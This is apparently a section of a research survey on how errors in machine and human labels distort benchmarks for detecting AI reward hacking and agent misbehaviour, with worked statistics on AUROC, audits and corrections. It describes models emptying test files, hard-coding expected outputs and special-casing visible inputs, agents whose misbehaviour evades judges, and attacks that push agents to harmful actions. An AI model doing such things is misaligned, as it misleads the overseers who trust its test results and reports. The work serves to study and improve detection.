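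The prompts encourage shortcuts by telling the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The read-only prompt also states that printing the expected outputs counts as success, so a hard-coded answer arguably follows the prompt. Jiang and colleagues still count it as a shortcut because they judge it against the designer's goal of a general solution that passes the hidden tests. When they removed the encouragement from the read-only prompt, the share of transcripts with shortcuts fell from about 22% to 0.9%. The dataset is therefore useful for testing detectors, but it does not show how often models cheat without such encouragement.

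#### Attempts and successful exploits

Each transcript has two labels. It is labeled an attempt if the final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible inputs or some other way around the evaluation. An attempt is also labeled a successful exploit if the solution passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

| | Transcripts | Attempts | Successful exploits |
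|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 71,817 | 13,481 | 627 |
| Read-only tests | 101,744 | 20,792 | 16,424 |

When the model can edit the tests, fewer than 5% of its attempts succeed. The rollout definition flags a rollout only when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so it would label nearly all the other attempts clean.

Detectors perform very differently depending on whether they are trained to find attempts or only successful exploits. On transcripts with editable tests, detectors trained on attempts found them with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.998, while the same kinds of detector trained on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65. The detector that scored 0.13 usually rated an honest transcript as more suspicious than an attempt, because its training labels counted failed attempts as negatives.

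The comparison is somewhat unfair, because almost all of the successful exploits in the training data came from read-only transcripts, where nobody can tamper with tests. So Jiang and colleagues trained two kinds of detector only on transcripts with editable tests, using equal numbers of attempts and exploits. The detectors trained on attempts scored 0.94 and 0.99, while those trained on exploits scored 0.44 and 0.18, which indicates that the label definition accounts for most of the difference.

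#### The 8,413 missing attempts

The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the puzzle, the original and final tests, the final solution and the results of running it. To save money, Jiang and colleagues at first sent the judge only transcripts that passed the visible tests or changed them, and skipped those with very short solutions. They automatically labelled every transcript they didn't send as clean.

This rule is safe for successful exploits, since a solution that fails the visible tests can't be one. An audit of the skipped transcripts showed that it is much less safe for attempted exploits. In a random sample of 1,000 skipped transcripts with editable tests, 104 contained a shortcut. In 99 of those, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution, so the length filter had removed them. Among skipped transcripts with read-only tests that failed the visible tests, about 7%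 contained failed attempts to hard-code or special-case the answers.

Jiang and colleagues then had the judge read every transcript of these kinds. This added 8,413 attempts that the original labels had missed, about a quarter of the 34,273 in the completed dataset.

The rule still labels 36,661 transcripts clean without a judge. Five of the 901 sampled transcripts of this kind contained a shortcut, which suggests that there are about 200 undetected attempts in the full set.

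#### How the ranking changed

The completed labels reversed the ranking of three detectors on the read-only transcripts. All three use Qwen3-8B's internal activations but combine them differently. The fixed readouts use the average and final activations, MultiMax uses the eight most suspicious tokens, and the attention detector learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows the AUROC of the same trained detectors against both sets of labels.

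| Detector | Original labels | Completed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readouts | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| MultiMax | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Attention | 0.975 | 0.996 |

With the completed labels, the fixed readouts fell from first to last and the attention detector rose from last to first. The completed labels also add 12 puzzles to the comparison, which may explain a little of the change. Under the original procedure, every read-only attempt had passed the visible tests, because the judge only saw attempts that passed. The fixed readouts had partly learned to recognise whether a solution passed rather than whether it cheated, which worked well on the original labels but not after failed attempts were included.

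Jiang and colleagues found an even clearer example in a simple detector based on changes to the test file. The test file can't change in read-only transcripts, so this detector should do no better than chance on them. One version had an extra input that was filled in only for transcripts the judge had read, which let it identify those transcripts and reach an AUROC of 0.883. The team discarded that version.

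These effects are easy to miss in the paper's main results, where the team also retrained the detectors on the completed labels. The fixed readouts' overall score fell from 0.982 to 0.974 after retraining, but this probably has more to do with how the retraining settings were chosen. Settings that did almost as well on the training data would have scored 0.989.

#### A second judge and a human audit

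Jiang and colleagues also compared the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 107,035 transcripts from earlier collections. The two models agreed on 95.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.90. This is good evidence that the labels don't depend much on which of the two models is the judge, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because both models received the same information and instructions. The comparison also can't reveal attempts in transcripts that neither model read.

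In the human audit, one annotator labelled 305 transcripts without seeing the judge's labels, using a language model to help interpret the code. The annotator's labels matched the dataset's on 97.0% of transcripts, with a kappa of 0.94. Two of the nine disagreements were clear mistakes by the judge, which had flagged programs that print a constant even though that constant is correct for every input. Five were about edits to the test file that the annotator did not consider shortcuts, and two were borderline.

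The audit deliberately covers every category, so 97% isn't an estimate of accuracy across the whole dataset. The language model's explanations may also have biased the annotator towards the judge's view. The audit found all 30 of the rule's "clean" labels correct, but the earlier sample of 901 is much better evidence about the rule.

### OpenClawBench: machine-made onset labels

OpenClawBench requires labels for whether a run is anomalous and, if so, where the anomaly begins. Liu and colleagues collected 31,264 runs in which agents built on six language models used software tools to carry out tasks. The benchmark records separately whether each run completed its task and whether the process was sound. Of the 31,135 runs that completed their task, 2,904 (9.3%) are labeled anomalous, for example because the agent ignored an error or wrote to a file before resolving what the user meant.

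Fixed rules first score each run for risk and suggest possible onsets, such as the first error or the first change to an outside file. These rules resemble labelling functions, but their suggestions are not votes. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the run and can accept, move or reject each suggestion. It works in four stages:

1. Decide whether the run needs a closer look.
2. Decide whether it is anomalous, and choose a type of anomaly from a fixed list.
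3. Mark the onset, the affected steps and the severity.
4. Check that these answers are consistent with one another.

People tend to date a problem's onset by its visible effects, so the model is instructed to give the step where the problem began, even if its effects appear later. It may leave the onset blank when there is too little evidence.

Each run then goes into a quality tier. There are 29,884 high-confidence runs, 514 with small faults that software could repair, and 866 unresolved ones. The tiers show whether an annotation is complete and consistent, a much weaker requirement than correctness. For the public dataset, the same language model labelled the runs again, and Liu and colleagues kept the 26,503 with confident labels. This filtering probably makes the benchmark easier, much like dropping transcripts that annotators disagree on.

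#### Twenty false alarms in 45

To test the machine's final labels, two people independently labelled 300 runs and settled their disagreements. The machine's labels matched theirs on 280 runs, or 93.3%. However, only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, so labelling every run "normal" would still have matched on 275.

The machine flagged 45 runs, which included all 25 anomalies and 20 false alarms, so its precision was about 56%. Its recall was perfect, but with only 25 anomalies the true figure could be as low as about 89%. The 9.3% figure comes from the earlier four-stage labels, which this check did not cover. If those labels contain a similar proportion of false alarms, the true share is closer to 5%.

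The 300 runs have no human onset labels. Liu and colleagues checked onsets in a separate set of 140 runs, chosen to include the rarer types of anomaly. In 97 of the 103 runs where the human consensus and the machine both found an anomaly, their onsets were within one step of each other. This agreement is weaker evidence if the runs are short, since a random guess in a five-step run would be within one step about half the time.

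The false alarms also affect which detector looks best. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on the machine labels. On other machine-labelled runs, it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4 with only brief instructions. On the 300 human-labelled runs, the scores were 0.58 and 0.29. But GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.56 when its prompt included the full definitions of the anomaly types. Much of the small model's lead therefore came from learning what the labeller counts as an anomaly, which GPT-5.4 could also learn from the definitions. The human-labelled set contains only 25 anomalies, too few to show which of the two is better.

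### Human scores for 15 of 54 directories

A benchmark can also combine labels from people with labels from a model, and the mixture can be hard to notice. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tested language-model judges that rate code quality from 1 to 5. Senior engineers rated 15 directories of code and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wahi then tuned a strong language model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to rate the other 39 directories.

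The paper's introduction says that expert human reviewers had already rated the code, but a later section explains that this is true of only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi acknowledges that for most of the benchmark, a judge's score therefore measures agreement with another model. Wahi also acknowledges that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

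The error is probably larger than 0.3 points on the other 39 directories, which were not used for tuning, because Wahi tuned the model on the engineers' scores and stopped when it came close enough. Even 0.3 points is large compared with some of the differences that matter. In an early prototype, an automatic optimiser deleted the judge's entire rubric. The judge stopped giving usable scores and the software filled in a 3 for everything, yet the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

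A simple remedy is to report results on the 15 human-rated directories separately. Fifteen directories are too few to rank judges that perform similarly, but a judge that does well on the 39 model-labelled directories and badly on the human-rated ones has probably learned to imitate the labelling model.

### Scale, coverage and the audit

Weak supervision makes some comparisons possible that would probably be too expensive with human labelling. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, calculate their detectors' AUROC separately for each of 239 puzzles and average the results, so a detector can't score well just by recognising which puzzles the model tends to cheat on. This requires many labelled attempts at each puzzle, some honest and some not. A large collection also contains enough examples of rare kinds of misbehaviour to study them.

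Collecting more labels doesn't make them more accurate. If a judge always misses hard-coded prices, a million of its labels will only measure agreement with that judge more precisely. A claim about actual misbehaviour needs an audit, and the audited sample limits how strong the claim can be.

The sample should include transcripts labelled by every route in use. An audit of the judge's verdicts alone would have missed the problem in HackTrace, because the missing attempts were among the transcripts that a rule had labelled clean. A random sample can also contain too few hacks. If 2% of transcripts are hacks, a random sample of 300 contains about six. Even if all six are labelled correctly, the labels could still miss nearly 40% of the hacks in the full collection.

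Auditors can find more hacks by oversampling suspicious transcripts, but they need to record each transcript's probability of being sampled to estimate error rates for the whole collection.

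## How label errors change a benchmark's results

An audit estimates how many of a benchmark's labels are wrong. Those errors can affect a detector's score much more than the error rate suggests, especially when misbehaviour is rare.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are truly bad. 90% of the bad transcripts are correctly labeled bad, and 2% of the good ones are wrongly labeled bad.

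| | Truly bad | Truly good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: bad | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| Label: clean | 5 | 931 | 936 |

The labels are right about 976 of the 1,000 transcripts, or 97.6%.

### A perfect detector on imperfect labels

A perfect detector flags the 50 bad transcripts and nothing else. Only 45 of those are labeled "bad", so its measured precision is 90%. There are 64 "bad" labels in total, so its measured recall is 45/64, or about 70%. A reader would conclude that the detector misses about 30% of hacks, when it misses none.

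Recall falls more than precision because good transcripts are so common that mislabeling 2% of them produces many wrong "bad" labels. If half of the transcripts were bad, the same error rates would produce 450 correct "bad" labels and 10 wrong ones, and the perfect detector's measured recall would be 98%. If only 20 transcripts were bad, its measured recall would be about 48%.

In the original example, a detector can exceed 70% recall only by flagging some of the 19 mislabeled good transcripts. Tuning a detector to climb this benchmark's leaderboard would eventually train it to reproduce the labeling errors.

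AUROC has a similar ceiling. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derived the relation while studying how to train classifiers on noisy labels. Let α be the share of "bad" labels that are wrong and β the share of "clean" labels that are wrong. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

Here α is 19/64, or 0.297, and β is 5/936, or 0.005. A perfect detector has a true AUROC of 1, so its measured AUROC is 0.698 + 0.151, or about 0.85. The loss comes mainly from pairs in which the transcript labelled "bad" is really good. The other transcript is usually good too, so the detector can only rank the two by chance.

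Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would have measured AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.78. The better detector still ranks first, but the gap is 30% smaller, so it takes more transcripts to distinguish the gap from noise.

The formula assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the detector's scores, both among truly bad transcripts and among truly good ones. If an audit has estimated α and β well and a detector measures 0.93 when the ceiling is 0.85, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The assumption has probably failed because the detector makes some of the same mistakes as the labels.

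### Errors that the labels and the detector share

An imperfect detector can outscore a perfect one if it makes the same errors as the labels. The table compares the perfect detector with two others that each catch 90% of the bad transcripts and flag 2% of the good ones. One makes its mistakes independently of the labels, and the other copies the labels exactly.

| Detector | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
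|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Independent errors | 70% | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| Copies the labels' errors | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The last two detectors find misbehaviour equally well, yet their measured scores differ by 36 points. In a milder case from HackTrace, completing the labels moved the top-ranked of three detectors to last place.

The risk is greatest when a language model produces the labels and another language model is the detector. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that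 discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

These results come from exam-style questions, so they are only indirect evidence about transcripts. But they suggest that replacing a judge with a better one may not make the judge's errors more independent of the detector's. Choosing a judge from a different developer should help somewhat.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) catches some errors without an answer key by pairing each claim with its logical opposite. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A benchmark's builder could similarly ask a judge, in separate conversations, whether an agent cheated and whether it did the task honestly throughout. This would expose inconsistent judgments, but it would miss a judge that never notices hard-coded prices, because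 that judge's two answers would agree.

### When one model's misbehaviour is harder to label

Researchers also use labelled transcripts to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 5% of transcripts and a new one in 10%. With the error rates above, the labels would mark 6.4% of the old model's transcripts and 10.8% of the new model's as misbehaviour. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4.4, but the new model still looks worse.

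Now suppose the new model hides its misbehaviour better, so the labels catch only 40% of it. They then mark 5.8% of its transcripts as misbehaviour, and the new model looks slightly safer than the old one even though it misbehaves twice as often.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether judges' error rates change from one agent to another. The main experiment covered 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, including 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Three language-model judges assessed each repair, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of running the tests. All three judges' error rates depended on which agent had written the repair, even when the task and test result were the same. In 8 of the 60 comparisons between versions (20 pairs for each judge), the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish.

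The judges accepted repairs that failed the tests more often when a more capable agent had written them. Better agents may make more convincing mistakes, but the tests may also explain part of the pattern, since they reject some correct repairs and a stronger agent probably writes more of those. Li calls the tests a reference standard rather than the truth, and no human has yet reviewed the repairs.

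### Labels that run late

Errors in an onset label can make a punctual detector look early. Suppose misbehaviour begins at checkpoint 6 of a training run, but the label puts it at checkpoint 9. The last column of the table applies a window like *StepShield*'s, which credits an alarm at the labelled onset or up to three checkpoints later, but not an earlier one.

| Alarm at checkpoint | True timing | Measured timing | Credit |
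|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | On time | 3 early | None |
| 9 | 3 late | On time | Full |
| 12 | 6 late | 3 late | Full |

If human annotators mark onset three checkpoints late and the benchmark reports average lead time, a detector that fires exactly at onset appears to give three checkpoints' warning. This error could produce a result like the three-checkpoint warning that Akter and colleagues reported. If the benchmark gives no credit for early flags, the alarm at onset counts as false, while one that comes six checkpoints late gets full credit.

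Labels can also be early on some runs and late on others. These errors may cancel in the average lead, but they still add to the measured distance. If a detector's root-mean-square error is 3 checkpoints, the labels' is 4, and the two errors are independent and average zero, the detector's measured error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 checkpoints. With the same labels, even a perfect detector would have a measured error of 4 checkpoints.

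To estimate a consistent delay, a builder can have experts carefully redate a random sample of runs and average the signed differences between the old and new dates. If the delays vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 checkpoints, redating 64 runs gives the average delay to within about one checkpoint. The builder can then subtract this average from each detector's average lead. Credit within a window is harder to correct because it depends on the dates of individual runs. The builder would have to rescore the detectors on the redated sample.

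### Correcting a rate with an audited sample

A benchmark builder can correct the estimated overall rate of misbehaviour without relabelling every transcript. Suppose a machine labels 8% of 10,000 transcripts bad, and people independently label a random 400 of the 10,000.

| | Human: bad | Human: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: bad | 16 | 16 |
| Machine: clean | 4 | 364 |

In this sample, the machine labelled 32 transcripts bad (8%) and the people labelled 20 bad (5%). By the human standard, the machine's rate is about 3 points too high. Subtracting this from its 8% rate on the full collection gives 5%.

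This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for the 95% interval around a corrected average. For each audited transcript, let the difference be +1 if only the machine said "bad", −1 if only the human did, and 0 if they agreed. Then

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the machine labels / 10,000)

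The variances are 0.049 and 0.074, so the corrected rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 audited transcripts, so having the machine label another 90,000 would barely narrow the interval.

#### Whether the machine labels help

The 400 human labels alone also give an estimate of 5%, with a margin of 2.1 points, so the correction in this example is slightly worse than ignoring the machine labels. The machine and human labels differ on 20 transcripts, as many as people labelled bad, which means the machine labels add about as much noise as they remove.

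A later method, *PPI++* (2023), fixes this by giving the machine labels an adjustable weight:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (machine rate overall − machine rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The term in brackets corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If the machine had labelled 10% of the sample bad instead of 8%, the sample would probably contain too many bad transcripts, and the formula would lower the human rate a little.

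*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out the best weight for yes-or-no labels and compares these methods with the older Rogan–Gladen correction. That correction uses the audit to estimate how often the machine catches bad items and how often it wrongly flags good ones, then solves for the true rate. In the example, every method estimates 5%, and the paper's formulas give the following margins.

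| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 |
| Human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 0.47 | 1.7 |

With the best weight, the 400 audited transcripts give as precise an estimate as about 620 human labels used alone. A builder who wanted a margin of 1 point would still need to audit roughly 1,200 transcripts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such an audit.

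The saving can be smaller when researchers compare two agents. Li found that adding a judge's verdicts to 80 audited tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions of an agent by only 5%. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few differences for the judge to help measure.

#### Small, borrowed and mistaken audits

Very small audits are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for such corrections and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Fifteen is far too few when misbehaviour is rare. If 5% of transcripts are bad, a random sample of 15 will contain no bad ones nearly half the time.

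The audit should sample the collection that the builder wants to correct, because error rates from an earlier audit can make the estimate worse. In the example of the two models, suppose a builder applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new model with the old model's error rates. The result is (5.8 − 2)/0.88, or 4.3%, which looks more trustworthy than the uncorrected 5.8% but is further from the true rate of 10%. When Li transferred calibrations between real agent versions in this way, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

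Even a large, random audit only moves the estimate towards the rate the auditors would report. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the audited labels as a gold standard, and Chen and colleagues treat the human label as the truth. If the auditors in the example recognise 60% of hacks and never raise a false alarm, their 5% implies a true rate of 8.3%, which lies outside the interval. Some of the 16 transcripts that only the machine flagged would then be real hacks, and the machine's original 8% would be closer to the true rate than the corrected figure.

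The audit also estimates a detector's recall much less precisely than the overall rate. If a detector catches 16 of the 20 transcripts that people labelled bad, its recall against the human labels could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Oversampling suspicious transcripts would narrow this range.

### Eleven datasets in one benchmark

A benchmark that combines several datasets also contains their label errors. RH-Detect, the benchmark by Quan and colleagues, combines 92,761 rows from eleven datasets and records how each dataset's labels were verified. The main experiment covers six of the datasets and 5,021 transcripts, about half of which are hacks. Six language models served as detectors without extra training.

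| Source | Transcripts | Multi-step tool use | Verification of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | No | Language-model judge |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | No | None |
| TRACE | 517 | Yes | People |
| MALT | 419 | Yes | People |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | No | Fixed rule |
| Matonski | 100 | No | Language-model judge |

Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest pooled AUROC, at 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.960. When Quan and colleagues instead averaged the AUROCs from each source, Gemini came first, with 0.951 to Qwen's 0.943. Pooling can change the order because it compares hacks from one source with clean transcripts from another. Suppose one source is 90% hacks and an equally large one is 10% hacks. A detector that recognises only which source a transcript comes from would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 but an AUROC of 0.5 within each source. RH-Detect's sources are close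 to balanced, so pooling can't have that large an effect on its results.

The differences between sources are much larger. For the four strongest models with results on all six sources, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other four. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%. The share of labelled hacks that the four models detected was also 25 to 28 points lower.

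The gap may well exist because long agent transcripts are harder to judge. However, MALT and TRACE are the only two of the six sources with agent transcripts and also the only two with human-verified labels, so Quan and colleagues describe the gap as an association. MALT and TRACE also differ from the other four sources in transcript length, tool formatting, the mix of hacks and how researchers elicited them.

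Random label errors could account for part of the gap, but not all of it. Qwen's AUROC is 0.978 on the other four sources and 0.878 on MALT and TRACE. By the formula from Menon and colleagues, label errors alone would cause that fall if α + β were about 0.21 higher on MALT and TRACE, taking the other labels as correct. In a balanced dataset, that means roughly one wrong label in ten, which is plausible. But the same calculation gives 0.16 for Gemini and 0.30 for Llama 4 Scout. If label errors were the only cause, the three figures would be about equal, because the models were scored against essentially the same labels. GPT-5 Nano even did better on MALT and TRACE than on the other sources (0.871 against 0.805).

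The other four sources may also make the detectors look too good. A language-model judge verified the labels on more than half of their transcripts, and language-model detectors may share that judge's errors. Nobody verified the labels on another 39%.

Reusing a dataset can introduce new errors too. RH-Detect replaces Countdown-Code's oracle with a rule that labels a transcript as a hack if a particular check is missing from the rewritten test file. This rule would miss hacks that change only the target number.

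Researchers could separate the explanations by having the same people relabel a random sample from every source, or by testing the detectors on agent transcripts with computed labels, such as those from Roth and colleagues' games. If the gap remained in both tests, agent transcripts would be the more likely cause.

### Labels from transcripts and from the environment

Labels for agents also depend on whether the labeller reads the transcript or inspects what the agent changed. *REDAgentBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. It contains 1,661 attacks meant to make an agent do something harmful in a simulated workspace, email account, browser, bank or external file store. The study covers six models and three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

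According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's blog, labels based on transcripts alone gave a rate of harmful actions 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower than labels based on the state of the environment did. At the average attack success rate of about 66%, the transcript labels would understate the number of harmful runs by 12% to 18%.

In about 18% of the confirmed harmful runs, the agent stated the relevant rule before breaking it. A reader who takes such a statement as evidence of good behaviour could easily mistakenly label the run clean.

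A difference between two rates also understates how many individual labels differ, because missed harm and false alarms partly cancel out. In the example at the start of this section, 24 labels were wrong, but the measured rate rose only from 5% to 6.4%.

A transcript is sometimes better evidence than the environment's state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark, MedAgentBench, in which an agent can read simulated health records but cannot change them. When the agent requests a change, the software checks the request's format and then reports success without altering the records. If an agent tried to enter a dangerous prescription, the transcript would show the attempt, but a label based on the final records would miss it.

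Labels based on an agent's transcript can also measure something different from labels based on the final outcome. Li compared two customer-service agents whose success rates differed by nine points when scored by the final state of a database. One judge that read the transcripts ranked them in the opposite order because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the database score. The judge may have detected real misbehaviour if the habit is something like skipping a required confirmation, but it was wrong if the habit is harmless. The benchmark has to define whether the habit counts as misbehaviour, and a builder with both kinds of evidence should keep both labels.

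### What to report

Readers can work out most of these effects if the benchmark publishes enough about each label. A record for one of the parcel agent's transcripts might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Hack |
| Source of the label | Language-model judge, with its version and instructions |
| Evidence seen | Full transcript and final files, without the agent's reasoning |
| Onset | Step 5 |
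| Onset rule | First action that breaks the written policy |
| Audit | One programmer, who had not seen the judge's label: hack, step 4 |
| Original dataset | Name and version |

The audit entry is stored beside the original label rather than replacing it. If a builder overwrites the automatic label, nobody can later calculate how often the automatic labels were wrong. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) stores each automatic label with its supporting evidence and any human correction. It also records whether the measurement applied to the run and whether a limit cut the run short.

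The builder should also publish the number of labels from each source, particularly for the subset that matters most. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which studies whether monitors can find the first error in a model's reasoning, does this well. Of its 237 labelled transcripts, 174 have a label from a human annotator, and the lead author settled the label for 42. The paper focuses mainly on 24 transcripts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of those. Readers can therefore see that the most important results depend heavily on one person's judgment.

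For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of 1,000 agent transcripts, two reviewers checked every transcript and a third resolved their disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 of the detailed labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. If each of the 497 unsafe transcripts has all three of these labels, the reviewers changed about one in nine of the detailed labels. The uncorrected labels would have been good enough for testing whether a detector recognises unsafe runs, but much less suitable for testing whether it can explain them. The reviewers could see the existing labels, so they may have accepted some errors that they would not have made themselves.

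Any rate that depends on machine labels needs an interval that includes the uncertainty from the audit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations with language-model judges typically report a single number with no interval.

The benchmark should report detector results separately for each original dataset and each label source, with the number of bad and clean transcripts in each. It can also report a pooled score. For onset, it should report early and late alarms separately, along with missed runs and false alarms on clean runs. If it also publishes the alarm times, other researchers can rescore every detector with corrected labels or a different onset rule.
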